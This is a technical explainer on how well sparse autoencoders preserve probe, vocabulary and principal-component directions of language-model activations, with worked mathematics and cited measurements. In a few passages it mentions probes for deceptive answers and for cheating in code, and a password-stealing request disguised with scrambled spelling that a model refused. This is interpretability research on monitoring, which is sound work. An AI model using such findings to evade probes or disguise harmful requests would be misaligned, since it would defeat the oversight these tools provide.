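# How well sparse autoencoders preserve probe, vocabulary and principal directions of activations

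## Sparse autoencoders, their error, and three kinds of direction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rebuild each internal state of a language model, a long vector of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that many of these directions stand for something a person can recognise, such as a language or a style of writing. They usually grade an SAE by the total error in the rebuilt vectors, but a low total can hide a large error in some directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, that explain 99.96% of the variance of the internal states but fail to explain 33% of the variance that lies outside one direction.

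Both figures are accurate and describe the same SAEs. One direction holds nearly all the variance, and the SAEs reconstruct it almost perfectly, so the overall figure is high even though they reconstruct the other directions much less well. How much this matters depends on which directions a researcher or the model itself uses.

### Activations and directions

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector that runs through the stack the *residual stream*. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs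 of all earlier layers. An *activation*, written x, is the stream's vector for one token at one layer. It has 768 numbers in the small model GPT-2 and 3,584 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

A *direction* in this space is a vector v of length one. The component of an activation x along it is the dot product v·x, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. With only two coordinates, the activation (3, 4) has a component of 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a component of 0 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. So there is no reason to expect any single coordinate, such as the 17th entry of an activation, to mean anything by itself.

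The feed-forward part of a single layer also typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them read from and write to the stream. If a model represents more quantities than the stream has dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, and no rotation of the axes can give each quantity its own axis. An SAE is meant to separate these quantities by learning many more directions than there are dimensions and allowing only a few of them to be active at once.

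### How a sparse autoencoder works

The simplest version to write down is the TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models at OpenAI. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation and multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, which has one row for each unit of the code. This gives every unit a raw score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets all the others to zero, which leaves the sparse code z. The decoder then multiplies z by W_dec, which has one column for each unit. Written out, the *reconstruction* is

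x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the i-th column of W_dec and no more than k terms of the sum differ from zero.

A *latent* is one unit of the code, with its own decoder direction dᵢ. Many papers use "feature" instead. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" because "feature" also means a concept the language model is supposed to represent, which an SAE may or may not have found.

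SAEs vary widely in size. Those that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B have 14,336 latents, of which 64 are active on a token. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released SAEs for activations of 4,096 numbers. They have about 64,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active on a token, depending on the SAE. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, trained on GPT-4 activations, has 16 million latents.

Training adjusts the two matrices and the offset to make a loss small. Its general form is

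L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and those of x̂. The second term is a penalty on codes with too much activity, and λ sets its weight. Early SAEs for language models penalised the sum of the latents' magnitudes (an L1 penalty), which has the side effect of shrinking every active latent towards zero. Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, penalises the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE needs no penalty because its encoder already caps that number, so its main loss is just the squared error. The average number of active latents per token is called *L0*, which equals k for a TopK SAE.

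This loss penalizes errors of the same length equally, whatever their direction and whatever that direction is used for. If activations hardly vary along a direction, the offset b can supply their average value, leaving almost no error for the latents to reduce. Since the SAE has 64 latents for each token, training will tend to use them for the directions in which activations vary most.

### The error vector and its size

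The *error vector*, e = x − x̂, is the part of the activation x that the reconstruction x̂ misses. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by fitting a linear map from x to e. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vectors, depending on the SAE, whereas it should explain almost none if the errors were featureless noise. The paper interprets this as evidence of large linear subspaces (whole groups of directions) that the SAE mostly fails to learn, which is a good reason to examine the error direction by direction.

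The usual summary does the opposite and adds everything up. The *fraction of variance unexplained*, or FVU, is

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation and both means run over many tokens. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 is no better than giving the average activation every time. "Variance explained" is one minus the FVU, so the 99.96% of Delisle and Tan's SAEs is an FVU of 0.0004.

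A second common test replaces x with x̂ partway through a run of the model and measures how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises. This rise is the *splice cost*. In Gemma Scope, it is higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on the output of a single part of a layer, although the FVU is roughly the same. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that even small errors in the stream harm the model's predictions because the stream is the only route from earlier layers to later ones.

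The increase in loss from splicing an SAE into a model is hard to judge on its own. When Gao and colleagues spliced their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. On another common scale, where zero means deleting the activation, the same SAE scored 98.2%. The second result sounds far better than the first, mostly because deleting the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

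FVU and splice cost both average over everything an activation contains. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, calls the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction quality "necessary but not sufficient" for judging them. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) illustrates this with two reconstructions of the same two inputs, each with two coordinates. Both reconstructions use one active latent per input and have a total squared error of 0.25, so L0 and total error cannot distinguish them. The first reconstruction gets only the first coordinate wrong, and the second gets only the second wrong. A linear readout of the first coordinate, even one refitted to the reconstruction, is therefore less accurate on the first reconstruction, while a readout of the second coordinate is less accurate on the second.

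### Three kinds of direction

If the total reconstruction error does not determine which directions a sparse autoencoder preserves, we have to choose which directions to check. Three natural sources are a person's labels, the model's vocabulary and the statistics of the activations.

**Probe directions.** A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a concept. A researcher runs the model on examples with and without the concept, saves the activations, and fits a vector of weights w and a constant c. For a new input with activation x, the probe computes w·x + c, called the *probe margin*, and classifies the concept as present if the margin exceeds a threshold. The probe's direction is w divided by its length.

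*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares two common ways to find w. A *difference-of-means direction* is the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones. Logistic regression adjusts w to classify the training examples as well as possible, so it can separate the classes better when the two averages don't show well where the classes divide.

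Probes are practical because they use activations the model has already computed, so running them takes little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest is a linear probe that averages w·x over all the tokens of a prompt. More elaborate designs did better on long prompts, and the findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

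A successful probe shows that a concept can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses the probe's direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a published probe for the truth of factual statements and removed its direction from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. The model's true-or-false answer changed on 18.1% of the statements, so this direction accounts for some of the behaviour, though far from all of it.

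**Unembedding directions.** To make a prediction, the model rescales the last activation and multiplies it by the *unembedding* matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the rescaled activation with a token's row is that token's score, or *logit*, and the model then converts the logits into probabilities. Each row is therefore a direction, and a larger component along it makes its token more likely. The component along the difference between two rows determines which of the two tokens scores higher. The model learns these directions during training, without human labels, and an error along them at the last layer changes the logits directly.

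The link is weaker at earlier layers, because later layers can still change the stream. Some of it remains, because whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless another layer removes it. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reviews linear techniques including the "logit lens", which applies the unembedding to activations from the middle of the model. The results already resemble next-token predictions.

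**Principal components.** The third source is the variance of the activations themselves. The first *principal component*, or PC1, is the direction along which activations from many tokens vary most around their average. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. The variances along all the components add up to the total variance, which is the denominator of the FVU, so the lowest-ranked components contribute almost nothing to that denominator.

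A researcher chooses a probe direction for its meaning, and the model's training ties each unembedding direction to a word, but principal components are ranked only by variance. Variance can be a poor indicator of meaning. A probe works well when the gap between its two classes is large compared with the spread along the probe's own direction, regardless of the spread along other directions. A probe can therefore read a concept accurately along a direction that holds a very small share of the total variance. A component can also hold a lot of variance without corresponding to any concept that anyone has labeled.

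### What an analysis of latents leaves out

People who work with SAEs mostly use the code z and the decoder directions. The Qwen Team, for example, uses latents to steer a model's output, classify toxic text in several languages, and reduce unwanted switching between languages during further training. All such work starts from the active latents. No latent represents the part of the activation that lies in the error vector, so an analysis of the latents cannot find it.

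The same holds for attempts to explain a probe with an SAE. Tiwari and colleagues approximate the probe's score as a sum over latents, in which each latent contributes its activity times the dot product of w with its decoder direction. This sum equals the probe's score on the reconstruction, up to a constant. The score on the real activation also includes w·e, which no latent accounts for. If w·e is large, a correct list of the latents that contribute to the probe's score may still explain little of what the probe detects.

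Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic encountered this problem in practice in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They used cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that rebuild the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks from sparse units, to graph how those units influence one another as the model produces an answer. What the transcoders miss appears in the graphs as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. The graphs were often informative anyway, but in one case the model refused a request for password-stealing software that was disguised with scrambled spelling, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The researchers therefore could not trace where the refusal came from, even though this is the kind of prompt for which a safety researcher would most want an explanation. They note that such an odd prompt is unlike the transcoder's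 training text, so large errors are unsurprising.

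## Measuring the error along one direction

A linear probe's score depends on one component of the activation, and so does the logit of a single word at the last layer. To find out what an SAE does to either of them, a researcher needs the error along that direction alone. For a direction u of length one, the *directional FVU* is

FVU(u) = E[(u·e)²] ÷ Var(u·x)

where E[…] is the average over many tokens and Var(u·x) is the variance of the component u·x over the same tokens. The scale is the same as for the total FVU, and values above 1 are possible. A latent that fires for an unrelated reason adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction, and if that direction overlaps with u, the result can be further off along u than a constant would be.

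Checking many directions takes little extra work. One run of the model over a sample of text gives both M, the average of eeᵀ, and C, the covariance matrix of the activations. The directional FVU is then uᵀMu ÷ uᵀCu for any direction u.

### From single directions to the total

Take any orthonormal basis u₁, …, u_d, meaning d perpendicular directions of length one in a space of d dimensions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the error vector is the sum of its squared components:

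‖e‖² = Σ (uᵢ·e)²

The same holds for x − x̄, so the total variance T is the sum of the variances Var(uᵢ·x). Write sᵢ = Var(uᵢ·x) ÷ T for the share of the variance that lies along uᵢ. Dividing the mean squared error by T gives

FVU = Σ E[(uᵢ·e)²] ÷ T = Σ sᵢ FVU(uᵢ)

The total FVU is therefore an average of the directional FVUs, weighted by each direction's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan use this identity to separate PC1's contribution to their totals from that of all other directions. The identity holds in every orthonormal basis, but the weights depend on the basis and are most unequal for the principal components.

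Probe directions and unembedding directions do not form such a basis. GPT-2 has about 50,000 vocabulary rows in 768 dimensions, so most must overlap with others. Concept directions probably overlap for the same reason. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions.

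When directions overlap, their errors no longer add up to the total. Suppose an SAE's error always lies along the first of two coordinates and has a mean square of 1. The mean squared error is then 1 along (1, 0) and 0.64 along (0.8, 0.6), which adds up to 1.64, more than the SAE's entire error. Opposite directions are the extreme case. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along its opposite. A direction and its opposite have the same directional FVU, so adding the errors of the two probes would count one error twice. Each probe's directional FVU is still valid. To measure the combined error of overlapping directions, one has to build an orthonormal basis for the subspace they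 span and add up the errors in that basis.

### The worst case for a given total

The squared component (u·e)² can never exceed ‖e‖². Dividing both by the variance along u gives an upper limit on the damage to any direction:

FVU(u) ≤ FVU ÷ s(u)

where s(u) is the direction's share of the variance. The two sides are equal when the whole error lies along u. With a total FVU of 0.01 and a direction that holds 0.1% of the variance, the limit is 10, which rules out almost nothing. Once a direction's share is smaller than the total FVU, the limit is above 1, and the total is compatible with an SAE that deletes the direction completely.

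Most directions have a share of the variance smaller than the SAE's total FVU, so the SAE could delete any one of them without exceeding that total. The shares in an orthonormal basis sum to 1, so the average share is 1 ÷ d. For Qwen-2.5-7B this is 0.00028, which is below the total FVU of Delisle and Tan's SAEs, so even their very low total does not guarantee that an average direction is preserved. An SAE with an FVU of 0.01 could also delete any set of perpendicular directions whose shares add up to 1%. If the variance falls off steeply from one principal component to the next, such a set could include most of the principal directions.

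The limit is loose for a real SAE, because reaching it would require perfect reconstruction in every other direction. It shows only that the total error is not enough to determine how well the SAE preserves a low-variance direction, so the error along that direction has to be measured directly.

### Shrinkage, shift and noise

Two SAEs can have the same directional FVU and affect a probe very differently. To see why, write t = u·x for the true component, t̂ = u·x̂ for the rebuilt one and t̄ for the average of t. Fitting a straight line that predicts t̂ from t gives

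t̂ = t̄ + δ + a(t − t̄) + n

The slope a measures *shrinkage*: at a = 0.8, the rebuilt component varies only 80% as much as it should in response to the true one. The constant δ is a *shift* of the average. The remainder n is *noise*, with an average of zero and no correlation with t. The error along u is then (1 − a)(t − t̄) − δ − n. When we square it and average over tokens, the cross terms vanish, which leaves

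FVU(u) = (1 − a)² + δ² ÷ Var(t) + Var(n) ÷ Var(t)

Deletion is the case a = 0 with no shift and no noise. The noise n is only the part that the line does not predict. An SAE is a fixed function of its input, so n may well depend on the topic of the text or on the concept that a probe is meant to detect.

In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the penalty causes shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the simplest case, a single latent that should rebuild the value 1 under a penalty of weight 1. Training minimises (1 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = ½, so the SAE outputs half the true value even though it could output all of it. To measure this bias in a trained SAE, they find the number γ for which x̂ ÷ γ is closest to x on average. An unbiased SAE has γ = 1, and a smaller γ means shrinkage. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports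 γ of about 0.98 for SAEs trained on a model that plays chess and about 0.80 for SAEs trained on one that plays Othello.

SAEs without a penalty on latent magnitudes largely avoid shrinking them. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained an L1 SAE, which has this penalty, and a TopK SAE, which doesn't, on a toy model that packs 32 features into eight dimensions. Bal then refitted the latents' magnitudes while keeping the same latents active on each input. This raised the L1 SAE's magnitudes by 22.5% and changed the TopK SAE's by 0.05%.

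An SAE with a γ of 1 can still change the size of some directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that γ equals E[‖x̂‖²] ÷ E[x̂·x], and high-variance directions contribute most to both averages. An SAE that reconstructs the activation perfectly along every direction except one, where it always outputs the average value, has a γ of exactly 1. They also point out that if an unbiased SAE makes any error, its reconstructions must have a smaller mean squared length than the originals.

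The same reasoning applies to a single direction and links shrinkage to noise. Suppose that t̂ has the same mean as t and that rescaling t̂ around this mean would not bring it closer to t. If the directional FVU is f, then the slope is a = 1 − f and the noise has f(1 − f) times the variance of t. At f = 0.5, for example, t̂ changes half as much as t on average, and its noise has a quarter of the variance of t. An SAE can therefore shrink a poorly reconstructed direction even when its training loss has no penalty favouring small values.

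### What a fixed probe loses and what a retrained probe recovers

Because x = x̂ + e, the margin of a linear probe splits exactly on every token:

w·x + c = (w·x̂ + c) + w·e

The term in brackets is the same probe's margin on the reconstruction, and w·e is what the SAE has removed. With a threshold of zero, the probe's classification changes when w·e has the same sign as the original margin and is larger in magnitude. If u is the probe's direction, the root mean square of w·e is √FVU(u) times the standard deviation of the original margins. A directional FVU of 0.04 therefore means a typical error of a fifth of that standard deviation. The error can be much larger. For a probe for cheating in code, Tiwari and colleagues found that w·e contained most of the average margin.

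This split applies to a *fixed probe*, one trained on original activations and then used on reconstructions without any changes. A shift harms such a probe by moving every margin by the same amount, which pushes some of them across the threshold. Noise harms it by making the two classes overlap more.

Shrinkage does not reduce the fixed probe's accuracy if the threshold is at the average margin, because both classes move towards the threshold without crossing it. The threshold is roughly there when the two classes are equally common. A probe for a rare concept usually has a threshold far above the average, so shrinkage can pull most of the positive examples below it. In both cases the margins get smaller, so a probe that converts its margin into a probability will produce less confident probabilities.

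A *retrained probe* is a probe fitted to the reconstructions. *FaithfulSAE* (2025), for example, fits logistic regression to reconstructions on four text-classification datasets. Retraining corrects shrinkage by increasing the weights and corrects a shift by changing the constant. Some studies fit only part of the probe. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) keeps a difference-of-means direction and fits only the constant, using logistic regression. Applied to reconstructions, this would correct a shift. Refitting cannot remove noise if the probe uses only the one noisy component.

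A retrained probe, however, can use the whole reconstruction, so it can also recover from changes that would ruin a fixed probe. If an SAE swapped two coordinates of every activation, a fixed probe on the first coordinate would read the wrong quantity, while a retrained probe would learn to use the second. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves a corresponding result for the code of a simple linear autoencoder. Rotating the code, together with the decoder, leaves every reconstruction unchanged, and a probe with access to the whole code loses nothing. A probe limited to a few latents can lose a lot, because the rotation can spread the information over many of them.

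A linear probe retrained on the reconstructions is useless if the SAE removes the difference between the class averages in every direction. This follows from a theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which Marks and Tegmark quote, that if two classes have the same average activation, the best linear predictor of the class is a constant. If any difference between the averages remains, so does some linear signal. A good score for a retrained probe shows that the concept is still linearly readable somewhere in x̂, but it does not show whether the concept is still where the original probe or the model's later layers read it.

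### A worked example

Suppose that activations have a total variance of 1,000 and that a concept is present in half of the inputs. The activations' component along the concept's direction averages +0.5 when the concept is present and −0.5 when it is absent. Within each class, the component is normally distributed with variance 0.25 (standard deviation 0.5). A probe that thresholds this component at 0 classifies 84% of inputs correctly, because each class average is one standard deviation from the threshold.

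The variance along the direction is 0.5, which is 0.05% of the total variance. Half of it (0.25) is the spread within the classes, and the other half comes from the distance between their means.

If the SAE deletes the direction and always returns the average, 0, the squared error is 0.5. That adds 0.05 percentage points to the total FVU, and accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance. If the SAE instead adds independent noise of variance 0.25, that adds 0.025 percentage points to the FVU. The variance within each class doubles to 0.5, so the class averages are 0.71 standard deviations from the threshold and accuracy falls to 76%.

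The table also includes a shift and a shrinkage, each producing the same amount of error as the noise. The retrained probe in the last column can use only this one component.

| Change along the direction | Directional FVU | Added to total FVU (percentage points) | Fixed probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Deletion | 1 | 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
| Noise of variance 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 76% | 76% |
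| Shift by +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 74% | 84% |
| Shrinkage to 29% of the true size | 0.5 | 0.025 | 84% | 84% |

After the shift, the positive class averages 1.0 and the fixed probe classifies nearly all of it correctly, but the negative class averages 0 and the probe misclassifies half of it. Shrinkage never changes the sign of a component, so accuracy stays at 84% however much the component shrinks, as long as some signal remains. When components shrink to a tenth of their true size, the directional FVU is 0.81, well above that of the noise, but the probe makes no additional mistakes.

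A real SAE would more likely combine shrinkage and noise in the way derived above. At a directional FVU of 0.5, it would halve the component and add noise of variance 0.125. Both probes would then score 72%, lower than with noise alone, because the noise is larger relative to the shrunken signal.

Deleting the concept would not noticeably change the total error. For an SAE with an FVU of 10%, it would raise the mean squared error in this space from 100 to 100.5.

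### Why probes often depend on low-variance directions

In the example, activations vary very little along the concept's direction. Training a probe for accuracy tends to produce such directions, for a reason statisticians have known since Ronald Fisher's 1936 work on linear discriminants.

Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations of two classes, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within each class, which we assume to be the same for both. For a probe with weights w, the average margins of the classes differ by w·Δμ, and the variance of the margin within a class is wᵀΣw. The best probe maximises the ratio of the squared gap to this variance:

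D² = (w·Δμ)² ÷ wᵀΣw

Let vᵢ and λᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Σ. Write gᵢ = Δμ·vᵢ for the gap along vᵢ and wᵢ = w·vᵢ for the weight there. With yᵢ = wᵢ√λᵢ, the formula becomes

D² = (Σ yᵢ gᵢ ÷ √λᵢ)² ÷ Σ yᵢ²

where Σ now stands for a sum over the components. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the sum of gᵢ² ÷ λᵢ, and it reaches that value when yᵢ is proportional to gᵢ ÷ √λᵢ. The best weights are therefore wᵢ = gᵢ ÷ λᵢ, or in matrix form

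w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, with D² = Σ (Δμ·vᵢ)² ÷ λᵢ

If two classes are equally common and normally distributed, the accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below D ÷ 2. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction in this case, given unlimited data.

Dividing by λᵢ gives large weights to components that vary little within a class. For example, two components might have within-class variances of 100 and 0.01, with class averages that differ by 2 along the first and 0.2 along the second. The first contributes 2² ÷ 100 = 0.04 to D², and the second contributes 0.2² ÷ 0.01 = 4. The second component therefore accounts for 99% of the separability and has 1,000 times the weight, even though its gap is ten times smaller.

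Similar sums appear in neuroscience. *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits* uses one to calculate the information that a group of noisy neurons carries about a stimulus, and finds that this information is lowest when the signal lies along the direction of greatest noise. *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations* notes that, in brain recordings, electrodes with small voltage changes can have large classifier weights, and it multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix before plotting them. For the ideal weights above, this multiplication recovers the direction of Δμ.

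The formula also shows how an SAE's errors reach such a probe. If the errors along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated, then

E[(w·e)²] = Σ (gᵢ² ÷ λᵢ) × (E[(vᵢ·e)²] ÷ λᵢ)

The error along a probe direction weights each component's relative error by the component's contribution to D², while the total FVU weights it by the component's variance. The two measures can therefore give nearly opposite weights to the same errors.

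Low-variance components dominate a probe only if the squared gap gᵢ² falls more slowly than the variance λᵢ from the top of the ranking to the bottom, which has to be checked empirically for each probe. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports one case, a language model fine-tuned in six stages on different datasets. The plane that best fits the six datasets' average activations holds only 1.13% of the activations' total variance, so an SAE that explains 98% of the variance could in principle delete it. Logistic regression also separated the first stage from the last visibly better than the difference of means did.

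In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated drawings of people and animals at known positions and passed them through DINOv3, a pretrained image encoder. Linear probes recovered the 12 position coordinates with an R² of 0.88, but the positions accounted for only 18% of the variance of the encoder's output. With larger models in the DINOv3 family, the R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of variance the positions accounted for fell from 25.7% to 16.9%.

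However, a quantity that accounts for a small share of the variance can still lie in the top-ranked principal components. In the main DINOv3 model, the top 17 of 768 components contained 90% of the variance that the positions could predict. The results for this encoder therefore support the claim that accurate probes can read quantities that account for a modest share of the variance, but not the stronger claim that these quantities lie in the lowest-ranked components.

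### Within-class and total variance

The eigenvalues in the formula for D² belong to Σ, the covariance within the classes, while the FVU uses the total covariance C. For two equally common classes in the same dataset,

C = Σ + ¼ ΔμΔμᵀ

The extra term is the variance from the distance between the class averages. In the worked example, it makes up half of the variance of 0.5 along the concept's direction. Replacing Σ with C would leave the best probe's direction unchanged but would give a separability of D² ÷ (1 + D² ÷ 4) instead of D². This value stays below 4 however far apart the classes are. In the worked example, it would be 2 instead of 4.

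A direction's share of the variance also depends on the text. Marks and Tegmark built datasets whose statements vary little except in their truth, and true and false statements separated along the top two principal components. In ordinary text, where subject and sentence structure also vary, the direction that separates true from false would probably hold a far smaller share. To apply the worst-case limit, a researcher must therefore compute the share on the same tokens as the total FVU.

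### Difference-of-means directions

A difference-of-means probe uses w = Δμ, without dividing by the variances. This is the best choice if activations vary equally in all directions within a class. Otherwise, the probe can be much less accurate than the best one. In the example with variances of 100 and 0.01, its weights are 2 and 0.2, so nearly all the spread in its output comes from the high-variance component. It scores 54%, compared with 84% for the best probe.

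If an SAE deletes the low-variance component, the total FVU rises by 0.02 percentage points. The best probe falls from 84% to 54%, while the difference-of-means probe stays at 54% because it hardly used that component. The directional FVU is 0.98 along Σ⁻¹Δμ and about 0.000002 along Δμ. A researcher who checked only the difference-of-means direction would conclude that the SAE had preserved the concept, although it had removed nearly everything that made the concept readable.

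There are still good reasons to use the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark argue that the direction found by logistic regression can differ from the one along which a model represents a concept, because logistic regression also adjusts for interference from other concepts. They tested this by adding each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measuring how far the model's output shifted towards "true", on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 matches the model's confidence on true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities, the effect was 0.77 for the difference of means and 0.13 for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two were close, at 0.58 and 0.55.

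Σ⁻¹ is also hard to estimate from limited data, because estimates of small eigenvalues are unreliable and dividing by them magnifies the errors. *Reducing multi-sensor data to a single time course that reveals experimental effects*, a study of brain recordings, notes that when the signal is weak, the corrected weights may no longer resemble the actual difference between the conditions. Regularisation limits these errors by keeping weights small, which also reduces a probe's use of low-variance components. Kutluozen and colleagues trained small networks to report two known quantities, with and without a penalty on large weights. All the networks reported the quantities perfectly, but the quantities accounted for 99% of the variance of the internal features with the penalty and 78% without it.

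*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces how a model builds up a concept along the plain difference of means, and applies the Σ⁻¹ correction only when measuring accuracy. It makes the correction within the top 200 principal components of the 2,304-dimensional activations, so the corrected probe cannot use anything outside those components.

Naming a concept therefore does not determine which direction to test. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes for truth at four strengths of regularisation, and every probe had a training accuracy of at least 98%. They also listed the 30 SAE latents with the largest weights for each probe, but the lists for the strongest regularisation and for none had an overlap of only 0.07, where 1 means identical lists. Probes that are almost equally accurate on the original activations can thus have quite different directional FVUs under the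 same SAE.

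## The first principal component can hide the error in all the others

In the middle layers of many language models, PC1 holds nearly all the variance, so it dominates the total FVU and can hide error in the other directions. Delisle and Tan measured how much error it hides in ten language models, an image model and several public collections of SAEs.

The cause is *massive activations*, which are huge, nearly constant values that a few coordinates of the residual stream take on a few tokens. These are usually the first token of a text and, in some models, also punctuation. Because the huge values always occur in the same coordinates, and variance grows with the square of the distance from the average, these few tokens can put 70–99.9% of a middle layer's variance on PC1.

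Sun, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that the largest activation in Llama 2 7B is about 2,000, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. Setting four of these massive activations to zero ruined the model's predictions, but fixing them at their averages did almost no harm. They therefore work like a constant that the model needs and carry very little information about the text.

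Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that if one such token's activation has squared length M and the squared lengths of all the others add up to R, at least M ÷ (M + R) of the total squared length lies along a single direction. In a text of 128 tokens whose first activation is 100 times as long as each of the others, this minimum is 10,000 ÷ 10,127, or 98.7%. The theorem applies to activations without the average subtracted, but subtracting it barely changes the share in this example.

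PC1's share of the variance also depends on the layer. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the extreme values to one or two early blocks of the model. The residual stream carries these values through the middle layers until a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. Delisle and Tan's measurements fit this account. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer.

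### Separating PC1 from the rest

The ten language models are GPT-2, four Pythia models (a family built for research), Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. Delisle and Tan ran each one on five million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with every passage cut off after 128 tokens. They trained TopK SAEs on the activations from the middle layer, with 64 active latents and a width four times the activation's dimension. They trained most of the SAEs five times from different random starting points.

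They call everything outside PC1 *content*. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, the general identity for directional errors becomes

FVU = w₁ FVU(PC1) + (1 − w₁) FVU(content)

where FVU(content) is the squared error outside PC1 divided by the variance outside PC1. The SAEs reconstruct PC1 so well that less than 0.3% of their squared error lies along it. Without the first term, the equation gives

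FVU(content) ≈ FVU ÷ (1 − w₁)

The total therefore understates the content error by a factor of about 1 ÷ (1 − w₁), which is 5 when PC1 holds 80% of the variance and 100 when it holds 99%. This approximation is accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models for which Delisle and Tan report both errors. For other SAEs, dividing a published total by 1 − w₁ gives at least an upper limit on the content error, because the term the approximation leaves out cannot be negative.

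In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance, leaving 0.112% for the other 3,583 dimensions. The total FVU is 0.00037, which means 99.96% of the variance is explained. Dividing this FVU by the share of variance outside PC1, 0.00112, gives a content FVU of 0.33, about 890 times the total FVU.

The table gives the results on 200,000 test tokens, ordered by total FVU.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content ÷ total |
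|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

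The SAEs rank very differently on the two measures. Qwen's are the best of the nine by total error but the worst by content error, while Pythia-70M's are seventh by total error and the best by content error. Differences in total FVU between SAEs for different models therefore mostly reflect how dominant PC1 is in each model.

Delisle and Tan report content errors of 12–33%, although the lowest value in these test results is 11.3%. Even a 33% error is lower than principal components achieve with the same budget. For Qwen, 64 fixed components outside PC1 leave 59% of the content variance unexplained, and the best 64 components for each token leave 47%. The SAEs have learned a good deal about the content, but much less than a reader would infer from the 99.96% figure.

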